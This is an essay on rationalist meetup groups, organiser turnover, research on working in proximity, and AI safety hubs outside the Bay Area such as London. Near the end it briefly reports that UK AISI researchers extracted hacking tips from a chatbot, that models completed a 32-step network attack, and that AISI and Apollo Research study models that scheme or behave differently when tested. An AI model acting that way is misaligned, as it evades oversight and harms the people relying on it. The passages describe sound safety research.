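Meetups in Boston and New York were usually smaller than that. Alexander was touring the United States that autumn, and the meetups he attended drew on average 6.1 times their usual crowd, compared with 1.6 times for those he did not attend. If the 6.1 average held in both cities, an ordinary meetup had about 23 people in Boston and 20 in New York, where the group had reported 7 to 15 two years earlier.

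Alexander lived in Berkeley, and local rationalists had plenty of other chances to see him and one another, so Berkeley's third place doesn't mean that its community was smaller than Boston's.

In the 40 groups with usable figures, mailing-list sign-ups averaged 77% of the group's previous attendance. Alexander found this implausibly large and planned to ask organisers a year later how many newcomers had become regulars, but the pandemic prevented this. He had already reported in Slate Star Codex's *Meetups Everywhere 2019* (2019) that some groups from the 2018 round had lasted or grown permanently.

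One of them was in Northampton, a small town in western Massachusetts. Twelve people came to its first meetup, and by 2019 about six came regularly. The group shrank for a while during the pandemic, but in August 2026 it still had the same organiser and met every other Saturday, usually with four to six people. It has lasted eight years in a place with few readers, though it has never been big enough to replace what people find in Berkeley.

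Berlin's spring meetup is much larger. Milli (2026), in *ACX Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*, expected 25 to 50 people, as in previous years.

Alexander enjoyed his tour but thought many of the meetups were superficial, with people discussing their jobs and favourite posts and then going home. He saw much closer communities where rationalists shared houses, and in some cities people were still mourning the loss of the main group house. He noticed that women were almost twice as common among organisers as among his readers. When a city had no group and he asked for a volunteer, a woman usually came forward. He inferred that most cities had enough interested readers but lacked something else, perhaps people willing to take the social initiative. If he was right, losing one organiser can hurt a group more than losing several regulars.

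### Where readers live

The counts in Alexander's 2017 appeal add up to 2,305 people who wanted a meetup. Only 288 of them, one in eight, lived in the five Bay Area cities on the list:

- San Francisco 148 + San Jose 58 + Berkeley 44 + Oakland 27 + Mountain View 11 = 288

New York had 195 readers interested in a meetup, the most of any city, and Berkeley had one more than Austin. These figures leave out cities with fewer than ten such readers, so the Bay Area's true share was even lower. But readers who already lived among rationalists in Berkeley had less reason to ask for a meetup, so the figures are a much better guide to the blog's audience than to its most active members.

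A commenter on the 2019 post divided the number of interested readers in each metropolitan area by its population. Oxford came first with 7.4 per 100,000 people, followed by Cambridge, England, with 6.7. San Francisco had 4.0. The table gives the results for the six cities whose groups matter most to the dispute.

| City | Interested readers, 2017 | Per 100,000 people | Meetups in the spring 2026 list |
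|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 195 | 1.0 | Manhattan and Brooklyn |
| Boston | 144 | 3.0 | Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| London | 121 | 1.1 | London |
| Seattle | 111 | 2.8 | Seattle and Bellevue |
| Melbourne | 29 | 0.6 | none, but one in nearby Geelong |
| Vancouver | 23 | 0.9 | Vancouver |

Melbourne and Vancouver had far fewer readers to recruit as new organisers, so losing the same number of people would have hurt them more.

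### Six cities from 2018 to 2026

**New York** has recovered since its group collapsed. The Manhattan meetup still uses the mailing list of Overcoming Bias NYC, which Will Ryan helped start in 2009. Its organiser in 2026 was Robi Rahman, who had run the Washington meetups from 2017 to 2019. As Jacob Falkovich had predicted, New York gained an experienced organiser from another city. The city also hosts the yearly East Coast Rationalist Megameetup.

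Seattle's rationalist community was doing well by autumn 2019. Alexander called it and the Bay Area's "really great", comparing them with about ten other cities he had just visited. His comparison is stronger evidence for Gaensbauer's claim that Seattle was thriving again than anything from Seattle's own organisers, who had a reason to present their community favourably. In 2026, Seattle and nearby Bellevue had separate meetups.

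In 2017, 29 readers in Melbourne asked for a meetup, but the first list had none there. Someone offered to host if Alexander came, but he had no plans to. In 2018 and 2019, a combined LessWrong and Slate Star Codex group met for dinner at the Queensberry Hotel, with the same organiser both years, and a LessWrong group was meeting monthly in 2022. Melbourne is missing from the 2026 list, which could mean that the group has stopped or that nobody filled in the form. Even if it has stopped, the loss of its leading members before 2018 is a poor explanation, since the group continued for at least four years without them.

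Vancouver was also missing in 2017. It had a meetup at the central library in 2018, a few months after Gaensbauer reported that the group was flourishing, and another in 2026 with a different organiser. Gaensbauer had stopped organising by the time he wrote *Changes in Community Dynamics* in 2022, but he didn't mention leaving for Berkeley. There is too little evidence from between 2018 and 2026 to say whether the group kept flourishing.

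By the time Alexander published his first list, London's group had been meeting every other Sunday in the same pub for ages, according to one member. The organiser has changed since 2018, and the seasonal meetups have grown, with about 150 people attending in 2021. One Londoner called them well organised but "a bit busy and overwhelming", and wanted something smaller in the south of the city. Huge meetups twice a year are consistent with the complaint from a visitor who found little of a rationalist community there, since people can attend every one for years without making a close friend.

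Boston had the biggest meetup in the world in 2019, which seems to conflict with the description of its rationalists as defunct after their group house broke up. Boston also has the best account of a healthy group outside Berkeley.

### Boston and Lighthaven in 2025

In December 2025 a Boston organiser who sees the survey reports from Alexander's rounds published *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*. It advises anyone who wants to move to Berkeley after a wonderful conference to ask first where the other guests live and whether that city has weekly meetups, because it may be closer to home and just as good as Berkeley.

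The author reports that Boston has regular events for LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten readers, effective altruists and two related online communities, and that a person could easily go to two a week. In a reply below the essay, a Boston organiser described looking for a free evening for board games and finding that every day of the coming week except Tuesday already had an event. The organiser did not claim that Boston matched the Bay Area, but thought a person could spend every night with half a dozen to a couple of dozen people of this sort.

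Baltimore's community, which is about ten years old, is also reported to be doing well. A resident of the Washington suburbs agreed. This person had tried to start regular casual events in Washington but kept driving to Maryland, where Baltimore and Rockville each had a cluster of rationalists. To this resident, Washington's relation to its neighbours seemed like San Francisco's to Berkeley. Regional hubs can apparently draw people away from nearby cities too.

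The author concedes that Berkeley has more rationalists than anywhere else and that Lighthaven runs the best events of their kind, but suspects that the gap is smaller than people think. As one piece of evidence, the author cites running into acquaintances by chance in Boston coffee shops, twice in Berkeley, and on about a third of trips to New York made for other reasons. The comparison is a little unfair to Lighthaven, where the author has spent more hours working than talking to people.

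In another reply, the former New Yorker who was thriving in Berkeley said they had an unlimited appetite for the company of rationalist friends and could spend nearly all their free time with them there. They still counted New York's 2019 gathering among the best weekends of their life. They thought people who would be satisfied with a weekly meetup and a couple of festivals a year had many options besides the Bay Area.

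I think this reply explains much of the disagreement about whether other cities recovered. Boston, New York and Seattle have recovered completely for people who want a weekly meetup, but people who want to spend every evening with rationalists are still better off in Berkeley, and they tend to make good organisers. So a city can hold plenty of meetups and still keep losing some of its most committed members.

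### Which groups survived

Comparing the 2018 and spring 2026 lists gives a rough test of whether local groups survived. The 2018 post, including later additions, has entries for 87 cities, not counting the battleship. Sixty-five of those cities (75%) also appear in the 2026 list.

| | Cities in 2018 | Also in spring 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 29 | 67% |
| Other countries | 44 | 36 | 82% |
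| Total | 87 | 65 | 75% |

Groups outside the United States did better, as Gaensbauer would have expected, since visas made it harder for their members to leave for California. But a gap of this size between two samples of about 40 could easily be due to chance. Three of the missing American cities have a meetup nearby: Denver has one in Boulder, Jersey City has one in Manhattan, and Norman, Oklahoma, has one near Oklahoma City. Counting these as survivors raises the share of American groups that survived to 74%.

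The American groups that disappeared were mostly in cities like Buffalo, Cleveland, Kansas City and Rochester, which hardly featured in the complaints about Berkeley. The Seattle and New York groups reported the heaviest losses, but both survived. A group in a big city can lose many people and still have someone to announce meetups.

### Departures, effective altruism and ordinary turnover

A group may have declined because its organisers moved to Berkeley, because its members started going to effective altruism meetings in the same city, or because its organiser stopped running it. In the first case, the organisers should now live in the Bay Area. In the second, the members should still be in town and still meeting. The third is ordinary turnover, which should affect groups everywhere, including those with no connection to AI safety.

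Some people did leave local groups for Berkeley. mingyuan, for example, was running the LessWrong group in Chicago in April 2017, and she later moved to Berkeley and coordinated meetups all over the world. Chicago had a different contact by 2018 and still had a group in 2026, while her coordination gave some help to groups in many other cities. Few people who move to Berkeley do anything comparable for the groups they leave.

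Gaensbauer thought in 2022 that rationalists elsewhere had become less resentful of the Bay Area. He attributed the change largely to the urgency of AI safety, which had persuaded people that spreading the community out would take too much time. Less resentment doesn't show that the groups had recovered, since people may have stopped complaining because they accepted the loss as necessary, and those who minded most may have left.

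Absorption by effective altruism probably explains more of the decline than the argument about Berkeley suggests. Gaensbauer wrote in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* that effective altruism had "eaten" rationalist groups elsewhere more than it had Berkeley's. Oxford and Cambridge may be later examples. They had the highest concentrations of interested readers of any cities in the 2017 survey, and both held meetups in 2018, but neither was in the spring 2026 list. They can't have run out of interested people, but Oxford was one of the main centres of effective altruism, so its readers had somewhere else to go. Student turnover is the obvious alternative explanation, since the person who first offered to organise in Cambridge was a first-year student.

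Effective altruists have also helped keep meetups going. In 2026 Portland had a joint group for both communities, the Madrid meetup used the local effective altruists' page, and the organiser in Timișoara, Romania, put both names on the sign. In Hobart, Australia, the effective altruism group had grown out of an Astral Codex Ten meetup, and the organiser was trying to combine the two again. Where the communities share members and venues like this, it makes little sense to ask which one absorbed the other. People with no interest in effective altruism lose out, as some did in Vancouver.

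Brisbane is the clearest example of ordinary turnover. The same man was the contact for its meetups in 2017, 2018 and 2022, so the group's decline was not caused by its organiser moving to California. Perhaps he had less time, or the regulars gradually stopped coming.

The names of the contacts give some idea of how common turnover is. In the 65 cities that were on both lists, at least seven had the same contact in 2026 as in 2018, and Prague probably did too. That makes 8 out of 65 after a little over seven and a half years. A steady loss of 24% a year would produce the same result:

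- 65 × 0.76^7.65 = about 8

That is near the 20% a year that the invented city used earlier to illustrate Gaensbauer's argument lost for ordinary reasons. It is far below the 50% a year the city lost once departures for Berkeley were added. At that rate, probably none of the 65 contacts would have been left by 2026. Also counting the 22 cities that dropped out as losses raises the estimate only to about 27%.

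This measure is crude. The contact is only one of a group's organisers and may have handed over the email address while still hosting every week. A few of the 2018 entries named nobody. The period also starts after the worst departures, so the estimate can't rule out much higher losses around 2015. But it suggests that since 2018 most groups have lost organisers no faster than might be expected of volunteer groups, and that most found replacements.

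Some contacts who disappeared from one city turned up in another. Rahman went from Washington to New York. The organiser of the 2018 meetup in Irvine, California, was hosting one on Long Island in 2026, and the address for Miami's 2018 meetup had the same distinctive domain as that of the 2026 contact in Belton, Texas. None of the three had gone to Berkeley, and their new cities gained people who already knew how to run a meetup.

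### What would settle the question

A count of cities cannot show whether experienced organisers were lost, because it can rise while their number falls. Suppose ten cities have six organisers each, and five of the six leave every city. Suppose also that beginners start meetups in ten new places, each working alone:

- cities: 10 before, 10 + 10 = 20 after
- organisers: 10 × 6 = 60 before, 10 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 20 after

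If the number of cities doubled while the number of organisers fell by two thirds, and half of those who remained were new to the work, the table of rounds would still look healthy. Nothing this extreme seems to have happened.

Better data would show who ran each group's events, when they started and stopped, and where they went next. It would also include attendance at ordinary meetups, since a famous visitor or a worldwide announcement can multiply the crowd. To separate Berkeley's effect from ordinary turnover, researchers would have to compare groups whose organisers moved there with groups whose organisers moved to other cities or stopped. If the groups recover equally fast, the problem is turnover more than Berkeley.

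Some of this information would be easy to collect now. The coordinator already surveys people after each round and knows who ran every meetup on the list. The coordinator could also ask organisers how long they have been organising and what happened to their predecessor, which would give useful answers within a few years. For the period before 2018, someone would have to interview the people who left New York, Seattle and Melbourne, and those who stayed, while they still remember the dates.

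## Does AI safety work need people in the same place?

Many rationalists moved to Berkeley because they expected to do better work near people who shared their aims. From March 2020 the pandemic made most of them work apart, which gives a partial test of that belief. Economists also used the office closures to study how working apart affects ordinary firms. Their results support sharing an office, especially for people still learning their job, more strongly than they support the idea that everyone in a field should live in the same city.

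### Berkeley during and after the pandemic

By September 2020 work and school had gone online, tenants could get out of expensive leases, and people could hardly see their friends anyway. One community member later recalled that the group houses that emptied had often broken up because their residents disagreed about how to respond to the pandemic, though not always with bad feeling. In *The Rationalist Community’s Location Problem*, mingyuan offered a guess that didn't involve work: most of those who stayed, like her, did so because they had friends there, hoped the others would come back, and weren't sure where else to go.

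One LessWrong commenter concluded from the experience that the community didn't need a single centre, since academics and many businesses manage with several. Another had learned they could do without a big community, but had no interest in online substitutes and now wanted between 7 and 200 people living on the same street.

Berkeley's rationalist community has regained its pre-pandemic size, though newcomers may have replaced many of the people who left. In August 2021, about 125 people came to an Astral Codex Ten meetup there, which mingyuan helped organise. That was close to the roughly 150 who usually came to open meetups and parties before the pandemic, according to *Location Discussion Takeaways*. By December 2025, the Secular Solstice was drawing far more people than in 2019.

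MIRI began to ask whether it should be in Berkeley at all partly because it had to try unfamiliar ways of working in 2020. When it gave up its search for a new site, it announced in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that it planned to rely less on its Berkeley office as an experiment. MIRI is still a Berkeley organisation. Its output during that year would be a poor guide to the effect of distance, because it was also rethinking its research strategy.

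More generally, the pandemic is a limited test because colleagues who had spent years together could still draw on old friendships and what they had taught one another. A productive year apart doesn't show that they would have done as well if they had never shared an office. New recruits, who had no such history, are a better group to study.

### What people gain from sharing an office

The most informative study is *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), which covers software engineers at a large online retailer. On average, they were 29 years old and had been with the company for only 1.4 years. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart or had members in distant offices or at home. The teams that had sat together lost the most contact when the offices closed,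 so the study compares them with teams that were already apart. Most studies of the pandemic lack such a comparison group.

At this company, colleagues had to review code before it went live. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their team received 1.92 more comments on each piece of code than engineers on teams split between the two buildings. After the offices closed, the gap shrank by 1.47 comments, a loss of 18.3% of the feedback. The lost comments were disproportionately ones that a computer model rated as helpful and well reasoned.

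Working a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as working several states apart. When a new hire worked elsewhere, feedback fell sharply even between the original members, who still sat together. This was probably because most teams followed a rule of "one Zoom, all Zoom", so one remote member moved the daily meeting online for everybody.

Emanuel and colleagues also studied the company's return to the office. Engineers came in 1.9 days a week on average, though the rule was three. Even so, those whose teams sat together improved more than those on scattered teams. They became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, a large change given that only 3.5% of all pieces of code had one. The newest and youngest engineers gained about twice as much as the average. Engineers who had spent more time on teams that sat together also kept writing better code after everyone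 had switched to working from home.

The more experienced engineers paid for this. They gave most of the feedback, and they wrote less code when they sat near their teams.

A study of an Indian IT company, *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2024), points the same way but is harder to interpret. It counted the ideas that more than 48,000 employees submitted to a company suggestion system. When everyone worked from home, the number of ideas held steady but clients liked them less. When the company moved to a mixture of home and office work, the number fell by 22%, from 0.009 to 0.007 per employee per month. Adjusting for longer trends gave an estimated fall of 0.006, or about two thirds, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. All the employees changed their way of working at the same times, so it is difficult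 to separate the effect of location from whatever else was happening.

The comparison between teams is more convincing. The drop was worse in teams where some members came in often and others rarely. But employees submitted an average of one idea in nine years, and for most of them, unlike for researchers, innovation was not a core part of the job.

### Influence among researchers

*Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on short distances between scientists. Its survey asked researchers in 15 fields to rate how much each of two papers they had cited had influenced their own paper, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (motivated the whole project). The survey covered about 12,000 cited works.

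Influence was greatest when the two authors worked at the same institution, and much weaker when they only worked in the same city. Colleagues whose research was very different from the respondent's own had the most influence. People tended to discover these papers by knowing the author or hearing a talk, and rarely through a database.

This is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way. Scientists may join a university because people there already influence their work, much as some researchers came to Berkeley because of MIRI. The survey also left out useful work that people never came across. Still, the steep drop between institution and city suggests that living in the same town is not enough.

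Duede and colleagues also summarise a study of Microsoft employees by Yang and others. When the company went remote, employees' contacts became more static and more confined to their own groups, with fewer links between distant parts of the firm. Losing such links may matter more to AI safety than losing feedback within teams, because people in a small field need to hear about work at other organisations.

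Working near each other makes people more likely to collaborate. *Proximity Matters* (2024), a paper on collaboration in AI research, cites Catalini's finding that sharing a location makes scientists 3.5 times as likely to publish together. But two people who write a paper together because their desks are close might each have written a better one with someone else.

### The review behind the 2020 debate

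Mingyuan had less evidence in 2020, when she argued that meeting in person matters for exchanging ideas and founding organisations. She cited a literature review on distributed teams that Habryka had commissioned. Its author thought the research was mostly poor and often old, and filled the gaps with personal experience, including a favourite job at an entirely remote company.

The review makes a better case for a shared office than for a shared city. It estimates that chance collaboration happens within about 30 metres, or one hallway. Beyond that, people still put up with the noise and distraction of an office but gain less from being there. The review also concludes that a team split between an office and other places does worse on nearly every measure than one that is fully in person or fully remote, because the people in the office assume that news has reached everybody when it hasn't.

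The later studies of the retailer and the IT company support the claims that proximity matters only over short distances and that split teams have trouble working together. Before those studies, one reader fairly objected that the research was too weak to justify such firm conclusions.

The author also described how distance would have affected work on the review. Working out with Habryka what he wanted went much better in person, because they could respond to each other immediately. The author could read the papers alone, but fitting the findings together took long stretches of concentration, and any interruption meant starting again. Much AI safety research probably follows a similar pattern, so a busy office could help at the start of a project and get in the way a month later.

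### New ideas over video

Experiments on brainstorming give the clearest evidence that being in the same room matters, although brainstorming is only a small part of research. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Andrews, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav in which teams thought of new uses for a frisbee and for bubble wrap. Half the teams met in person and half met over video, and the in-person teams produced 15% to 20% more ideas. The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 1,490 engineers in five countries, whose suggestions could lead to new business ventures, and the in-person teams had about 15% more ideas.

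Video didn't make the teams worse at choosing their best idea, and it didn't reduce trust between them. Levav and Brucks think that staring at a screen narrows people's thinking, while people in a room let their eyes and minds wander. If that is right, colleagues can get the benefit from a meeting without living near each other. A team with members in Berkeley, Prague and London could meet in person for a week whenever it had to plan something new.

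The literature review also gave an optimistic view of visits. Some of the studies it covered found that visits built as much trust as working side by side, though its author doubted the exact figures.

### What people gain from sharing a city

The largest study of distance in research is *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023), which analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patents. It classed a team as "onsite" if all its members were in the same city, even if they worked at different institutions, and as remote if they were spread over two or more cities.

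They measure a breakthrough by whether later work cites a paper without also citing the research that paper built on. Scores run from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while a 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero. The table shows the share of papers and patents that scored above zero. The unadjusted figures for remote teams cover teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

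| | Same city | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, unadjusted | 28% | 22% |
| Papers, adjusted | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Patents, unadjusted | 67% | 55% |
| Patents, adjusted | 58.2% | 56.5% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in field, period, team size and experience, and compare the same authors in both kinds of team. For a small group that publishes ten papers a year, they imply:

- 10 papers × 0.9% = 0.09 extra breakthroughs a year, or one every 11 years

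With the unadjusted gap of 6 percentage points, the group would gain one breakthrough about every 20 months. The true rate could be between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, because Lin and colleagues also adjusted for the strength of ties between team members. If living in the same city strengthens those ties, the adjustment removes part of the benefit they were trying to measure. "Breakthrough" also overstates the achievement, since a fifth of all papers qualify. Remote teams did better on a more familiar measure, citations in the first five years.

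The findings on how teams divide the work seem more relevant to AI safety. Scientists helped to conceive the research for 63% of their papers when they worked with people in their own city, compared with 51% when they worked remotely. The drop was largest for junior researchers, who were more likely to carry out somebody else's plan when they worked remotely. In a same-city team, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the work together, however unequal their reputations. In a remote team, the chance was 33% for equally cited authors but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other.

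These figures can't show whether the city itself matters, because many of the same-city teams presumably shared a laboratory or a corridor. The survey by Duede and colleagues suggests that sharing a workplace explains much of the difference.

The evidence for cities is stronger in research on technology clusters. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors. Those who moved to a city with more inventors in their field produced noticeably more patents, and better ones. He concluded that clustering raises the country's total patent output, so the gains in big cities outweigh the losses in the places people leave. In computer science, the ten largest clusters held 69% of the field's American inventors.

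This is the best support in the research for moving to the Bay Area, but it would also apply to a few other cities. An AI researcher who leaves a small town for Boston or Seattle also joins a large cluster. The clusters studied were far bigger than a community of 400 people, and most inventors in the Bay Area cluster have nothing to do with AI safety. The research supports living among many others in one's field, which isn't quite the same as living among rationalists.

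*The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025), the newest study of research after the pandemic, adds little to this. It covers 1.6 million preprints. After 2021, co-authors increasingly worked at different institutions and farther apart. Over roughly the same period, papers began to receive fewer citations in their first year, even excluding those about COVID-19. Venturini and colleagues suspect that the cause was a lack of spontaneous conversation. They may be right, but much else changed after 2020, and the earlier study found that distant teams were cited more.

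### What this means for a small research group

An organisation can keep the benefits of an office when it moves if everyone goes. MIRI's researchers would have sat as close together as before if they had all moved to Peekskill. Moving half of them to a second building across Berkeley might have lost them as much feedback as moving that half to another state. MIRI and CFAR were about the right distance apart in 2013, when they took a single floor together.

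MIRI's plan for 2021 looks riskier. It had some staff in Berkeley and others elsewhere, which resembled the arrangement that did worst at the IT company and caused the wider harm at the retailer. The damage would have been smaller if each pair or trio working on the same problem had stayed together. Researchers who mostly worked alone would have been less affected, and might have liked the quiet.

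The case for an office is strongest for newcomers. AI safety attracts many people in their twenties with no research experience, who resemble the retailer's new engineers more than its senior ones. But they need somebody to learn from, and MIRI had so few research fellows that an hour one of them spent teaching a beginner used up a much larger share of the field's expertise than an hour of a senior engineer's time at a retailer. The teaching is still worthwhile if the beginner stays in the field for years.

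A city probably helps less through casual feedback than by letting people change jobs and take what they know with them. If a ten-minute walk is enough to stop most casual feedback, people in separate offices across the Bay Area can't be teaching each other much on an ordinary day. At the retailer, engineers who had trained on teams that sat together were more likely to leave for better jobs while the offices were closed, and the company lost its investment in them. But a field loses nothing when a researcher moves to another organisation with the same aims. Mingyuan's point that people can change employers without moving house is therefore a better argument for a hub than chance conversations are.

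An organisation that requires people to move also loses those who refuse. According to the literature review, no study had tried to measure how much better a team could be if it hired from anywhere. This matters more in AI safety than in retail, because very few people can do some of the work. If the only two people in the world who are good at a problem live in Prague and Boston, losing one of them would be far worse than a 3% or 4% penalty for working apart.

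These estimates are all based on work that is easy to count, such as comments on code, suggestions and patents. AI safety includes theoretical research, in which a single good idea might be worth more than a decade of ordinary papers. The estimates could badly understate the value of being together if such ideas come from long conversations between people who know each other well, or overstate it if they come to people who are left alone.

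### How to find out

AI safety is too small to settle the question by counting breakthroughs. A common rule of thumb gives the number of papers a study needs from each kind of team for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It is 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the average share of breakthroughs and d is the gap between the teams:

- adjusted gap: 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.009² = about 32,000 papers
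- unadjusted gap: 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.06² = about 830 papers

The field might eventually measure the second number, but not the first. Feedback is more practical to measure because there is so much of it. The main feedback data in the retailer study covered only 1,055 engineers, but they received 174,014 comments. A shared office for AI safety groups could reassign desks by lottery every few months and record who comments on whose drafts. Within a year or two, this would show how much the distance between researchers' desks affects the feedback they give each other.

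Testing the effect of a city would take longer. A training programme with places in both Berkeley and London could randomly assign applicants who would accept either city. A few years later, it could compare the two groups' jobs, their collaborators and what senior researchers think of their work. The two offices would need to be equally good, or the comparison would again measure the effect of the office. The programme should also count the applicants who would accept only one city, to show how many people a single hub would exclude.

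Organisations that went partly remote after 2020 could help answer this question by publishing who worked where, how often they met, and which projects they started together or dropped. Data on researchers who joined during the pandemic closures and met their colleagues only later would be the most useful.

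## Can AI safety work grow outside the Bay Area?

London had a fairly weak rationalist community in the 2010s, but by 2026 it was the largest centre of AI safety work outside the Bay Area. The essay *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the cities with most of the field's talent. It gives honourable mentions to Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge.

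Seattle, Melbourne and Vancouver, whose losses were prominent in the complaints about Berkeley, appear in neither group. The essay gives Seattle as an example of a city with many technology workers and no AI safety hub. AI safety work has spread well beyond California, but mostly not to the places that lost their organisers.

### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met as researchers at University College London. Local rationalists are not known to have influenced the choice of city. Yudkowsky, a Californian rationalist, introduced the founders to Peter Thiel around the time of that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco, and Thiel became an early investor. Hassabis has recalled that Thiel doubted anyone could build a major technology company outside Silicon Valley, and that the founders had to persuade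 him otherwise. Google bought the company in 2014, and it stayed in London.

Legg had worried about advanced AI for years, and DeepMind hired safety researchers while the subject was still unfashionable. Jan Leike joined in 2016 after a short time at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Rohin Shah joined in 2020, directly after his PhD at Berkeley.

Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has become one of the largest producers of AI safety research. By one count, its staff wrote or co-wrote 107 safety papers, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Some of those staff work in California, so the figure overstates London's output. Still, a safety researcher who wants to work beside the people building the most advanced AI can do so in London.

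### The AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. They told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating, with large consequences for jobs and national security. That November he announced the institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

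The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a summary of an interview with the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, puts the total staff at about 200. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, a figure that probably excludes the policy and operations teams.

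The newspaper also set AISI's £360 million of government backing against the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive this year. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because £360 million would last AISI more than five years at its current budget. The annual figures are a fairer basis:

- AISI: £66 million, or about $88 million
- American centre: about $10 million

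AISI still has almost nine times as much. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Much of AISI's work is attacking AI systems to find out what they can be made to do. One team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In another project, researchers found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would usually take 20 hours. They also study whether models notice they are being tested and behave differently, and whether chatbots can change people's political opinions.

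AISI pays for research elsewhere too. Its Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025).

All this is hard to reconcile with the claim that serious work must be done near San Francisco. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to test the model's safety. AISI released its findings six days later.

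AISI depends on companies in San Francisco for that access. It has no regulatory power, and The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. AISI, however, says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Moving to California would not end this dependence, because companies could still refuse its requests.

People from rationalist and effective altruist circles helped to staff AISI, though no group from those circles founded it. Jade Leung, one of its leaders, worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute before she led a team at OpenAI. She became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Xander Davies, the young American who leads the red team, helped to start a student AI safety group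 at Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its advice to applicants. Some posts need a security clearance, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain.

### Apollo Research and the London Initiative for Safe AI

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, employs researchers to study scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. MATS, a Berkeley programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, says its alumni helped found Apollo.

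Apollo Research had about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe in 2026, according to one of its job advertisements. It says that in 2025 it ran tests for all the major AI companies and worked with OpenAI on ways to make models scheme less. Its London office shares a building with the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which rents desks to small organisations and independent researchers.

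Fox, Brozowski and colleagues explain in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* why they opened LISA in September 2023. London was the only city outside the Bay Area with offices of all the major AI companies. It had many researchers and engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California, because of visas, partners, family or a dislike of the culture. The British government had shown interest in AI safety, and its officials were within half an hour of the researchers. But hardly anyone had paid for shared workspaces for these researchers.

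LISA's backers were promoting their own project, but they had tenants to support their claim of demand. Apollo, the start-up Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, all moved in. So did several training programmes, including ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills needed for safety research. LISA had not yet advertised beyond word of mouth.

Community ties mattered much more at LISA than at AISI. Two leaders of MATS, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, were on LISA's founding team, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, sat on its advisory board. Effective altruists still use the building. LISA's events calendar includes a talk by the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and a session for people who have just attended an effective altruism conference.

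The money also came largely from effective altruists, through three grants from Open Philanthropy:

- £640,000 over two years for the shared office, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*
- £563,600 for general support, in a later grant that Open Philanthropy announced
- £1,268,000 for general support in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025)

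The three grants add up to about £2.5 million ($3.2 million). MIRI had received more than four times as much from the same funder by 2022. The three grants would pay for about two weeks of AISI's work, so LISA looks like a cheap way to help a city's small organisations get started. It may be cheap partly because London already had many people who needed a desk.

### Training places in London

MATS first used London mainly for its extension, several months in which researchers finish projects they began in Berkeley. In 2024, it accepted 36 of the 50 applicants for the extension. Based on percentages MATS reported, about 16 of the 36 chose LISA's office in London, four chose Berkeley, and 16 worked remotely.

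Visas explain some of London's lead. A foreigner could get permission to do independent research in Britain for up to six months, while visits to the United States usually ended after three. Some mentors were also in European time zones. Preference played a part too, since some researchers already living in the United States worked remotely even though they could have used the Berkeley office.

Of those in the London group who signed up for LISA, 58% came regularly, 25% came less often and 17% hardly came at all. Still, Henry Sleight, the only MATS staff member in London during an earlier extension, wrote that the extension "would not have been possible without LISA". His statement is in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, where praise is to be expected, but he also reported that one researcher took a job with a LISA tenant and several others started projects with people they had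 met in the building.

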